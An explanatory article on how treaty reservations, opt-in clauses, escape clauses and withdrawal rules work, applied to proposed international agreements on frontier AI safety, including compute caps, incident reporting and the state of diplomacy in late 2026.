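# Uniform treaties and opt-in instruments for international AI safety standards

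## How treaties let states vary their obligations

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. A uniform treaty imposes the same duties on every state that joins, and none may exclude or change them. Other treaties let each state drop a duty, soften it or take on an extra one, usually by filing a formal notice. Governments have used both designs for decades in fields such as human rights, shipping and disease control, and they now face the same choice over artificial intelligence. The AI rules under discussion mostly concern frontier models, the most capable systems at a given time. Typical proposals would require tests before release, access for outside evaluators and prompt reports of serious incidents. A uniform treaty would hold all its members to the same requirements, but a government that dislikes one clause may stay out altogether. Optional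 duties make a treaty easier to join, but they also make it harder to tell from membership alone what a state has promised.

### From signature to binding duty

Most of the law on how treaties work comes from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which was concluded in 1969 and took effect in 1980. The United States never joined the convention, but governments generally accept it as an authoritative statement of the rules.

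A state usually joins a large treaty in two steps, signature and then ratification. In most modern treaties, signing does not yet oblige the state to carry out the text, but Article 18 of the Vienna Convention obliges it not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify. Ratification is the final consent. The government obtains whatever approval its constitution requires, often a vote in parliament, and then sends a document to the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's records. A state that missed the signing period can accede instead, with the same effect.

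Even after a state ratifies a treaty, the duties in it may not apply yet. A treaty enters into force only when the conditions in its text are met, such as ten ratifications, or ratification by certain named states. A treaty with sixty signatures and four ratifications may therefore not bind any state.

### The tools for varying a duty

*Flexibility in International Agreements*, by the legal scholar Laurence Helfer, sorts the devices that make a treaty more flexible by the stage at which they operate and by who uses them. The table lists the main formal devices.

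| Stage | One state acts alone | The states act together |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | Reservations, declarations, interpretive statements, limits on the territory covered | Provisional application, splitting a text into several treaties or parts, phasing in duties, setting ratification thresholds |
| In force | Escape clauses, self-judging exclusions, later notices | General exceptions, special treatment for developing countries, delegation to courts or organisations, amendment |
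| Ending | Denunciation and withdrawal | Limited duration, suspension, termination |

Helfer also listed informal practices. A government can interpret a vague term to suit itself, withhold money from the treaty's institutions, stop attending meetings or simply not comply. Some scholars he cites treat non-compliance as a safety valve. A device that one state invokes usually reduces uncertainty for that state alone, while a collective device reduces it for all parties.

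An example can show how these tools differ. Suppose a treaty requires each party to report a serious AI incident within 72 hours, and one government wants more time.

A reservation is a statement that a state makes on its own, when signing or joining a treaty, to exclude or change the legal effect of a provision for itself. General treaty law supplies the rules for reservations, so the drafters need not have planned for them. An opt-out is a right written into the treaty. The provision applies by default, but a party may release itself by giving notice. With an opt-in, the provision binds only the parties that declare their acceptance. A government that does nothing is therefore bound under an opt-out but not under an opt-in. Alain Pellet's *Fifth report on reservations to treaties* (2000), written for the United Nations, calls the opt-out an "exclusionary clause" and the opt-in an "optional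 clause", and adds a further type in which a state must choose between provisions.

A party makes such a choice by giving a formal notice called a declaration. For instance, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI requires each party to declare how it will deal with private companies. Diplomats also use the word "declaration" for joint political statements, which create no legal duty.

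Negotiators can also divide an agreement into several treaties. A framework convention sets aims and institutions, and separate protocols add specific duties for the states that ratify them. A government could join an AI framework convention and attend its meetings without ratifying a protocol on incident reporting.

An ordinary amendment binds only the states that accept it, so the old and new versions both remain in force, sometimes for decades. Under tacit acceptance, an amendment binds every party that does not object before a deadline. Drafters tend to reserve this procedure for technical annexes. It would suit a list of dangerous model capabilities, which might need revision every few months. Obligations can still vary, because a party that objects in time can usually keep the old rule.

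Withdrawal ends the obligation entirely. Where a treaty has no exit clause, a state may leave under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Helfer reports that in a random sample of 142 treaties studied by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau, 60 per cent had exit clauses. Human rights agreements almost always had one, while more than half of the security agreements did not. Most of the sample was bilateral, so these shares may not carry over to large treaties. Exit clauses most commonly require six or twelve months' notice, and the great majority do not require a reason. A government that gave such notice under an AI treaty would have to keep reporting through perhaps two generations of models.

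Helfer compares all such provisions to insurance. A state unsure how burdensome a treaty will be is more willing to sign, and to accept demanding terms, if it can adjust its obligations later. But if exit is too easy, governments will use it whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and the other parties, expecting this, will put less effort into complying themselves. If exit is too hard, negotiators may fail to agree at all, or the parties may break the treaty when compliance becomes more burdensome. Helfer gives no formula for how easy exit should be, and there is probably no general one.

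### How the law of reservations arose

Reservations deserve the closest look because they are available by default whenever a treaty doesn't address them. Parisi and Ševčenko trace the history of this default in *Treaty Reservations and the Economics of Article 21 (1)*. Until the late nineteenth century, a state had to accept a multilateral treaty whole or stay out. Later, a state could propose a reservation, but it took effect only if every other party agreed, at least by silence. The Dutch government, as depositary, rejected a British reservation to an 1899 convention on maritime warfare under this rule. Latin American states adopted a different rule in the Havana Convention of 1928, under which a reservation changed the treaty between the reserving state and those that accepted it, so one treaty could contain many slightly different bilateral bargains.

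Reservations to the Genocide Convention of 1948 made it necessary to choose between the two systems. Several governments attached reservations to their ratifications, and the UN Secretary-General did not know whether to count those ratifications towards the number needed for the convention to enter into force. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether a state could be a party while keeping a reservation if some parties objected to it and others did not.

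In 1951 the judges answered yes, by seven votes to five, provided the reservation was compatible with the object and purpose of the Convention. They began from the old principle that no state is bound by terms without its consent, which by itself would have supported requiring every party to accept a reservation. But they also considered what was special about this treaty. Its drafters wanted every state to join. Majorities had adopted its articles one by one, so outvoted states needed some room for reservations if they were not to leave. And the parties had no private advantages to trade, only a common interest in preventing genocide. The judges concluded that participation should be wide and that no reservation should conflict with the Convention's basic purpose.

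The rules do not specify who decides whether a reservation is compatible with a treaty's object and purpose. Each state judges for itself, so two governments can honestly reach opposite answers about the same reservation. Parisi and Ševčenko think this favours the reserving state, since the Court assumed that other parties would try hard to find a reservation acceptable.

Articles 19 to 23 of the Vienna Convention turned the opinion into general rules. Under Article 19, a state may make a reservation when it signs or joins a treaty unless the treaty prohibits the reservation, the treaty permits only specified reservations that do not include it, or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Drafters who want a uniform treaty can therefore include a single sentence prohibiting all reservations.

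Article 20 sets out when other states must accept a reservation. If the treaty expressly authorises the reservation, no other state needs to accept it. If few states negotiated the treaty and each joined on the understanding that all would apply the whole text, every party must accept. A reservation to the founding treaty of an international organisation ordinarily needs the consent of the organisation's competent body, which would matter for any future AI agency. In all other cases, the reserving state becomes a party once one other state accepts. A state is taken to have accepted if it does not object within twelve months of being notified or by the date it joins the treaty, whichever is later. A state that objects still has treaty relations with the reserving state unless it definitely says that it does not want them.

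Article 21 sets out the legal effects, which the four-state example below illustrates. The last two articles cover procedure. Under Article 22, a state can withdraw a reservation or an objection at any time. Article 23 requires reservations, express acceptances, objections and withdrawals to be in writing, and a state that makes a reservation at signature must confirm it at ratification.

### Four states and a 72-hour deadline

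Suppose four states, A, B, C and D, ratify the treaty that requires them to report AI incidents within 72 hours, and the treaty does not mention reservations. A makes a reservation extending its own deadline to 30 days. B accepts the reservation, which it can do by raising no objection for a year. C only objects, while D objects and also states that it refuses treaty relations with A. We assume for now that the reservation passes the object-and-purpose test.

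| Pair | What each owes the other | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Reports within 30 days, in both directions | Article 21(1) |
| A and C | The rest of the treaty; the 72-hour deadline does not apply between them, and C has not agreed to 30 days | Article 21(3) |
| A and D | Nothing under this treaty | Article 20(4)(b) |
| B and C, B and D, C and D | Reports within 72 hours | Article 21(2) |

In the second row, the Vienna Convention disapplies the provision "to the extent of the reservation", and lawyers can disagree about what that leaves. On a narrow reading, A and C must still report to each other, but with no fixed deadline. On a broad reading, the whole reporting article drops out between them. On either reading, C's objection does not secure reports within 72 hours, and it may leave C with a weaker claim than B, which accepted the reservation. D objects more strongly but loses more,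 because A no longer owes D even the duties that A accepted without reservation. If A hosts most of the world's frontier laboratories, this harms D more than A.

In practice, states would challenge the assumption about object and purpose. If the treaty exists to give early warning, a month's delay arguably defeats its purpose, and C could call the reservation invalid. A would reply that its reports still arrive and help others learn. No authority settles the dispute unless the treaty creates one.

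The first row might deter A from reserving at all, because A cannot hold B to 72 hours while allowing itself 30 days. Parisi and Ševčenko think this reciprocity is probably why reservations are fairly rare even though the law favors the state that makes them. (Their introduction conflates the rule for accepting states with the rule for objecting ones, but the argument still holds once this is corrected.) Let *b* be the benefit a state gets from the other's prompt reports, and *c* the burden of sending its own, with *b* greater than *c*. For simplicity, assume late reports bring no benefit and impose no burden. If both states report promptly, each nets *b* − *c*. Without reciprocity, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by reserving whatever the other does, because it avoids *c*, so both reserve and end with zero. Under Article 21(1), A's reservation also releases B, so A would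 lose *b* to avoid the smaller *c* and has no reason to reserve.

The result depends on symmetry between the states. Parisi and Ševčenko illustrate it with an extradition treaty, where neither government knows whether it will next request a fugitive or hand one over. If A hosts several frontier laboratories and B hosts none, B has few incidents to report. B's reports are then worth almost nothing to A, but A still bears the burden of its own reporting. For A, *c* now exceeds *b*, so A does not lose by releasing B.

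The restraint weakens further when the duty protects people outside the bargain. Suppose A and B both host laboratories, but a quick warning mainly benefits hospitals, software users and bystanders, whether in other countries or at home. A government that gives their losses little weight has a small *b* even though the total benefit is large. B also gains little from its new freedom to report late, which only exposes more people. Parisi and Ševčenko make the same point about human rights. If the Taliban reserved a right to deny girls education, they argue, the United States would gain nothing from having the same right. They note that reservations to human rights treaties are nevertheless not rare. The flexible rule of 1951 itself arose from a treaty of this kind.

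Much proposed AI safety law resembles the human rights case more than the extradition case. A duty to test a model before release protects anyone the model might harm, and letting B skip its own tests does not compensate them. Pairwise bargains also matter much less if reports go to a common secretariat, because A then files one report, on day 30, and every party reads it that day, whatever it said about the reservation. Reciprocity should still have some force between two governments that both host advanced laboratories and fear each other's accidents.

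### Four ways to score a treaty

Whether flexibility helps depends on which outcome one measures. Uptake means how many states join, how quickly they join, and how much of the regulated activity they host. For AI, the amount of activity matters most, because 150 ratifications from states without frontier laboratories may cover very little frontier development.

A treaty's depth is how far it requires states to change what they would have done without it. A shallower treaty can attract more states. According to Helfer, a government that wants a deep agreement can settle for a small group of like-minded states, or widen the group with payments, technical help or flexible terms.

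A party complies when it does what it has accepted, so a reservation can raise the compliance rate while worsening the outcome. After its reservation, state A complies by reporting to B on day 29. If A had accepted the 72-hour rule and reported on day five, it would have been in breach, but everyone would have known about the incident 24 days sooner.

A treaty's effect is the difference between what states did and what they would have done without it. States can comply fully with a shallow treaty without changing what they do. A demanding treaty can have a large effect despite many breaches, if governments that used to report nothing now report most incidents, some of them late. A treaty's effect is hard to measure because states choose which treaties to join. If the governments that accept a 72-hour duty are those whose agencies already worked to that deadline, their compliance is not evidence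 that the treaty changed their behavior. This selection effect is a particular problem for optional duties, because each party picks the ones it can meet.

### Where states stood in late 2026

By late November 2026, states had no binding treaty on frontier AI safety. The Council of Europe's convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Indian Express column *AI global governance needs China to sign on* finds only "vocabulary without obligation" in the looser global arrangements, which are OECD principles, a UNESCO recommendation, summit declarations and a UN scientific panel.

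The closest thing to a common position is a political statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched at the United Nations on 21 September. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes its main passages. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The Greek outlet Enikos noted that the statement does not call for a slowdown or pause.

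Press counts of the signatories differ. Pajhwok Afghan News' *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026), relaying Al Jazeera, reported twenty countries and the European Union. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) reported 21, and Enikos reported 22. Asianet Newsable named eighteen endorsing states besides the two sponsors, and the president of the European Commission. That list supports a count of twenty states plus the EU. Counting the EU as a signatory would explain 21, but the source of 22 is unclear. The exact count matters less than the fact that the United States, China and India did not sign.

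Washington's refusal goes beyond this one document. At the General Assembly, President Trump said that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). In the Security Council, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised international control. On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump repeated that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", Korea JoongAng Daily reported. Renata Dwan, who worked on the UN's Global Digital Compact, told Mark Leon Goldberg in an interview that several developing countries had suspected that safety talk was a way to keep the technology from them, though she now sees more agreement on managing risk.

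The United States has been willing to talk to China directly. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported China's commerce ministry as saying that the two countries held their first AI dialogue in September, during their trade talks. At a summit in Washington days later, they agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a further exchange, which the White House promised "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026", according to statements printed in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, before leaving for Shenzhen, listed the aims as avoiding misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control, and having a direct line for serious incidents.

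Bessent afterwards announced a narrower result, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. The details of the incident channel were still unsettled on the day the leaders met, according to the Brazilian magazine Veja. An oral understanding has no depositary and no text to which a state could enter reservations. Still, an incident channel between the two leading AI powers is the symmetrical case in which each side could expect to lose something by reporting late.

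Talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties, ended in Geneva on 21 November, two days after that meeting, with less than most participants wanted. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on binding rules. The conference instead told a group of government experts to develop an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and pointed to the 163 states that had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee a month earlier.

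Accounts of the American role differ. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, drawing on Reuters, listed the United States with Russia and Israel as opponents of the proposal. RBC-Ukraine, drawing on the Guardian, reported that Russia was stalling while the American delegation sought a non-binding consensus text. Both accounts can be true, since a government may work hard for an agreement because it is non-binding.

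The opponents had power because the parties to the weapons convention adopt texts by consensus, which lets any one government block a new protocol. The convention consists of a short general treaty and a set of protocols, and a state can join while accepting as few as two of them. A new protocol would have bound only the governments that ratified it, so Russia could have let the others write one and stayed out.

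## The case for one set of rules for all parties

Such a protocol would have limited its members' weapons while Russia kept its own. Supporters of uniform treaties start from this problem. They argue that a government will accept a burdensome limit only if its rivals accept the same one and it can check that they comply.

### Why rivals would want identical limits

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, apply this argument to AI that far exceeds human ability. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards such systems as a threat to human survival. If the United States paused alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before a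 third developer caught up. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed earlier proposals and found a milder version of the same worry, that states competing with each other could neglect safety.

A game between two rivals shows why each one's confidence in the other matters. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to hold back their most advanced AI work or to race. Each scores the outcome at 10 if both hold back, 8 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. Both prefer that both hold back. But a government that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* expects 10*p* from holding back and 2 + 6*p* from racing. It therefore holds back only if *p* is above one half. An exemption for the rival lowers *p* even if the rival means no harm.

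The result changes if each government scores racing alone at 12. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, and only penalties can sustain the agreement. Scher and colleagues reject this scoring and call the incentive to cheat illusory, because they expect everyone to lose a race to superintelligence. Much of their case depends on whether leaders come to share that expectation.

A single standard also makes inspectors' work easier. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under the same ban as every other party. When investigators later attributed sarin and chlorine attacks to its air force, Syria disputed the facts, but it could not claim to have accepted a weaker rule. The other parties suspended its voting rights in 2021. If Syria had entered a reservation, they would first have had to settle whether it was valid and which of them it affected.

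Even a modest exemption could defeat a limit on AI training. Scher and colleagues' draft would let people keep small groups of AI chips outside monitored buildings, up to the combined power of 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. Running at half their theoretical speed, 16 H100s would need about four years to complete the largest training run that the draft permits. If one state were allowed to leave groups of 1,600 unmonitored, a developer there could reach the same limit in about two weeks and then exceed it. Anyone breaking the rules could also claim that chips found by inspectors belonged to an exempt site.

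Research exemptions would have wider effects, because results cross borders. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If one state kept the right to pursue such efficiency improvements and its results spread, after three years a permitted training run anywhere could achieve what takes 27 times as much computation today. The other parties would have to lower their limits to make up for the exception.

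Exceptions may also spread through politics, because companies under the full limit will ask their governments why a foreign competitor faces a looser one. An accepted reservation also loosens the other parties' obligations toward the reserving state, so the first exception automatically creates others. All these arguments are strongest for limits that one violator can defeat, and weaker for rules that mainly benefit the state that applies them.

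### Treaties that forbid reservations

The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest to what these arguments recommend. Under Article I, each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, according to the text in *Provisions of the Convention Which Shall Have the Force of Law* from NACWC, the Indian body that implements the treaty. Article XXII, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XXII Reservations*, prohibits any reservations to the articles. It allows reservations to the annexes, which list chemicals and set out inspection procedures, only if they are compatible with the Convention's object and purpose. A party might therefore reserve its position on a procedural detail, but not on the ban itself or on its general duty to accept inspection.

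The table compares this treaty with three others that restrict reservations. The figure of 193 comes from the United Nations' record of the treaty's status, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*.

| Treaty | Clause on reservations | Choice that remains | Parties | Notable absentees | Notice to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Article XXII | Compatible reservations to the annexes | 193 | Egypt, Israel, North Korea | 90 days |
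| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Article 18: "No reservations may be made to this Protocol" | None | 198, including the EU | None | One year, after an initial four years |
| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea | Article 309: no reservations or exceptions "unless expressly permitted" | Article 298, on some kinds of dispute | About 170, including the EU | United States, Turkey, Israel | One year |
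| Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court | Article 120: "No reservations may be made to this Statute" | Article 124, on war crimes for seven years | About 125 | United States, China, Russia, India | One year |

The Law of the Sea Convention forbids reservations because its drafters negotiated it as a package. Naval powers gained rights of passage, coastal states gained economic zones 200 nautical miles wide, and developing countries gained a share in the management of the deep seabed. If the convention allowed reservations, a state could keep what it gained and drop what it conceded in return. Article 298 allows a narrower exemption, under which a party can declare that it does not accept compulsory adjudication or arbitration of disputes over sea boundaries, military activities and certain other matters, as China did in 2006. The party is still bound by the underlying duties, but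 other parties have more trouble enforcing them.

The founders of the International Criminal Court allowed a temporary exception. Under Article 124, for seven years after joining, a state can refuse the court's jurisdiction over war crimes committed by its nationals or on its territory. France and Colombia used the clause, and Ukraine invoked it for its own nationals when it ratified in 2024. The parties agreed in 2015 to delete the article, but seven-eighths of them must ratify the deletion, and too few have done so.

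States can still vary their duties under a treaty that bans reservations. OPCW (2015), a volume from the organisation that runs the Chemical Weapons Convention, records declarations that states made when they joined. Under general treaty law, a statement's effect determines whether it is a reservation, so a "declaration" that released a state from an article would still be forbidden. The convention does leave room for reservations to its annexes, and the United States used it when it ratified in 1997. It set a condition that no sample collected on its territory may go to a laboratory abroad, which is in effect a reservation to the verification annex. Domestic law can cause more trouble. The American implementing act of 1998 lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. An AI treaty that depends on visits to data centres could face the same problem.

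The ban on reservations also does not ensure that all parties have the same duties. The Montreal Protocol gives developing countries later deadlines than rich ones, though the treaty sets those deadlines and a government cannot choose its own. Membership also varies widely among treaties with the ban. Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol, but four of the largest military powers have not joined the International Criminal Court. The table cannot show how much the ban affected membership, which is a question for statistical studies of participation.

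### Two AI proposals with common limits

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, each party agrees not to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. The draft defines the term as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can predict which training run would produce such a system, so the draft limits the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

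| Size of the training run | Rule under the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved techniques only, consent of American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Ban |

These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Companies could keep running existing models, but every party would have to bring its larger groups of chips under monitoring and stop research that advances AI towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers are guesses, and set them low because a limit that proved too high could not be corrected after a disaster.

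They think every country should eventually join, but the United States and China must join first. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but might be unable to join as a state. They suggest an arrangement like the one for nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts although it is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The draft imposes the same limits on all parties but does not give them the same powers. The United States and China alone form the first Executive Council, and each can veto its decisions. A French laboratory planning a run of 10²³ FLOP would need approval from both countries' inspectors. The two governments could also amend the agreement for everyone by agreeing between themselves. This should make decisions quick, but it also gives other states a reason not to join. A companion text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, shares power more widely.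 Published on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book on extinction risk, it has a conference in which each party has one vote and a council of 15, with five permanent seats and ten elected ones.

The closing articles of the draft by Scher and colleagues cover revision, duration and withdrawal, but not reservations. The companion text has no clause on reservations, signature or ratification. Both texts are illustrative and meant for negotiators to complete, but the omission of reservations leaves the Vienna Convention's object-and-purpose test as the main safeguard. A reservation allowing a government to train above 10²⁴ FLOP would plainly fail this test. The result is less clear for a reservation allowing a government a week to admit inspectors to a suspected site, instead of the 24 hours in both texts. Its rivals would object that a week is long enough to move the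 chips, and they could cite Article I, under which each party accepts all the verification arrangements. If the agreement counted as the founding treaty of an international organisation, the Executive Council would presumably have to consent to the reservation. A sentence modelled on Article XXII would avoid this dispute.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a less restrictive Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It would let developers train models above a computation threshold if they pass audits of the model, their security and their risk management. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would carry out or oversee the audits. If they found a risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would ideally cover civilian and military models, public and private, without the exemption some other plans give an international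 laboratory. It would need the United States and China as parties to be effective.

Scholefield and colleagues would let the safety institutes set the compute threshold. The proposals they reviewed put the main threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range, so agreement on one number may be hard. They do not discuss reservations or give a rule on withdrawal. If a treaty had no withdrawal rule, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention would apply, and it would be uncertain whether a party could leave.

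Even a ban on reservations would not stop two institutes from applying the same words, "unacceptable risk", and reaching opposite decisions about similar models. Scholefield and colleagues accept that evaluation is an immature science and quote the British institute's warning that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also expect institutes to rely on one another's results, since each may get full access only to models built in its own country. A lenient institute could then weaken the treaty as much as a reservation would. A computation limit is a cruder measure of danger, but inspectors from rival states are more likely to agree on whether a developer has exceeded it.

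### When major states stay out

If a treaty allows no exceptions, a reluctant government can stay out, as the United States has with the Law of the Sea Convention. The Reagan administration refused to sign in 1982, mainly because of the rules on seabed mining. To win over the United States, other governments rewrote those rules for all parties in 1994. Germany and Britain joined in the following years. The United States signed the revision but has never ratified it or joined the convention.

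The Montreal Protocol is the best reply to this objection. Governments concluded it in 1987 to cut chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and it took effect in 1989. Any state would benefit from a repaired ozone layer whether or not it gave up the chemicals, so each had a reason to leave the cuts to others. The parties countered this incentive with trade restrictions. Article 4 required each party to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-parties within a year and to stop exporting to them from 1993. Later measures covered goods that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Each new party closed another market to non-parties, so states lost more trade by staying out as membership grew. A non-party could avoid the restrictions by showing that it already met the Protocol's requirements.

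Trade pressure alone would have been hard on poor countries that had done little of the damage. The Protocol gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had pressed for such help.

Governments also needed to tighten the rules as the science improved. Under Article 2(9), they can adjust the timetable for a chemical already on the list. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. The adjustment binds every party six months after formal notice, including those that voted against it. The parties used such adjustments to move rich countries from a 50 per cent cut in the main chemicals to a complete phase-out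 by 1996. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which each state must ratify for itself.

Proposals for AI include equivalent measures. Scher and colleagues would deny AI chips to non-parties. Under the text from If Anyone Builds It, there would be a presumption of approval for chip sales between parties and a presumption of denial for sales to outsiders. Access to chips would become a benefit of membership. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives. They describe a plan by Trager and others in which an international body would certify states that meet common standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

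Withholding chips would work best against countries that depend on imports, and would do much less to bring in the United States, whose companies design the leading chips, or China, which is building its own supply. The ozone negotiators had a large advantage because the United States was a major producer of the chemicals and wanted controls. Industry could also see substitutes coming, whereas a company told not to train a larger model may have nothing comparable to sell. If Washington and Beijing had already agreed, trade measures could probably bring in most other states. The Montreal Protocol is much weaker evidence that such measures could get the two to agree in the first place.

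Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They sketch a path that starts with joint declarations and limited information exchanges between the United States and China, then adds notice of large training runs, and sets binding limits only in later stages. For states that still refuse to join, they would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, parties could sabotage or bomb facilities being used to build superintelligence, even in a country that never joined. That goes far beyond the Montreal Protocol. The treaty would not bind that country, so the parties would have to justify an attack under the general law of self-defence. Scher and colleagues argue that this law allows pre-emptive action, but many governments would dispute that, particularly if the attack were based on a forecast about a training run.

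### Withdrawal as the remaining opt-out

Uniform treaties usually let a party withdraw, which frees it from all the rules at once. But more than half of the security agreements in Koremenos and Nau's sample had no exit clause, so an AI treaty between military rivals could omit one without being unusual.

Withdrawal does less damage to a common standard than a reservation, since the state that leaves also gives up the benefits of membership. But an exit clause is most useful to a government that has decided to escape its obligations. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The United States lawfully left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice.

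Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that an agreement require four months' notice of withdrawal and allow withdrawal only for extraordinary events. He assumes that China and the members of NATO agree to cap the computation used in training, while some less advanced countries remain outside. One of those countries then obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre. The notice period must be short enough for the parties to leave in time to stay ahead of that country. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale centre takes 12 months, but the fastest completed construction of a frontier data centre took about four.

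A four-month notice period is shorter than most treaties require. According to Finke, it falls at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed. But it is not unusually short for arms control, since the Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days.

Scher and colleagues prefer 12 months because they worry more about the state that leaves. During that year, it would have to remove its larger groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips from its territory, or make them permanently unusable. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the parties could still act against it. A government could therefore formally leave, but it would not regain the freedom it had before joining. A state that had decided to race might well refuse to give up any of this hardware. Scher and colleagues mention stronger mechanisms meant to prevent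 this, which they left out of the draft, including switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips.

Finke's reasoning does not fully answer this concern, because a short notice period protects the parties against a newcomer but leaves them more exposed to one another. Companies in the United States and China would keep large data centres under his agreement, since it limits training but probably not the use of existing models. A government that withdrew could therefore start a prohibited training run as soon as its notice expired, without building anything. Its main rival would have had four months to prepare, while Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months.

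Finke would drop the exit clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. He bases this partly on the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships and allowed no exit before the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in 1934 and left on the first permitted date. By this reasoning, bringing in the remaining capable states, or keeping chips from them, would also make it safer to drop the exit clause.

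Even without a withdrawal clause, a determined government would have a legal argument for leaving. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal, under strict conditions, after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks the most likely ground would be a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance to overtake its members. But negotiators who had discussed that possibility would find it hard to claim that they had not foreseen it.

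## The case for letting states choose their obligations

Withdrawal releases a government from every duty in a treaty, including those it was willing to keep. Supporters of flexible treaties would rather let a government drop or soften one duty and remain a party. They believe that a government that can't commit partially will often not commit at all, or will make a full commitment and later break it.

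### Insurance against unpredictable costs

Helfer (2006) examined the link between reservations and risk in *Not Fully Committed?*, and his later chapter sets out the insurance argument for flexible clauses in general. Suppose, for example, that a treaty requires each party to give foreign evaluators access to its companies' frontier models. One government values the yearly benefit of taking part at 6 and intends to comply. The burden in any year has a 70 per cent chance of being 2, a 20 per cent chance of being 8, and a 10 per cent chance of being 40, perhaps because access would expose a military secret. The expected burden is 7, so the government stays out, even though the benefit would exceed the burden in most years.

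Suppose the treaty also has an escape clause, which lets a party suspend a duty for a time without leaving the treaty or breaking it. If the government suspends, it pays the other parties 5 in compensation and loses that year's benefit. It will therefore suspend only when the cost of access is 40. Its expected gain is 0.7 × 4 − 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 × 5, or 1.9, so it joins. The other parties get its compliance nine years in ten instead of never.

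The burden attached to suspension has to fall within a certain range. If there were none, the government would also suspend when the burden of access was 8, and it would comply only seven years in ten. If suspension carried a burden above 24, the government would stay out, as before. Some scholars whom Helfer cites argue that a well-chosen burden lets treaties adapt to domestic pressure when they might otherwise fail.

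Escape clauses have a long record in trade law. Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947 let a government restrict imports that seriously injured its producers, but the government had to compensate the other members or face retaliation. Governments used the article 150 times between 1950 and 1994. According to Helfer, compensation and retaliation became rare over those years, and governments instead had to prove that specific circumstances justified an exception. Other members could dispute that proof before the World Trade Organization, as they did when the United States put emergency tariffs on steel in 2002. The judges ruled against the tariffs, and the United States lifted them in 2003. An AI treaty with escape clauses would probably also need a central institution with the authority to reject unjustified exceptions, and the United States now opposes that kind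 of institution.

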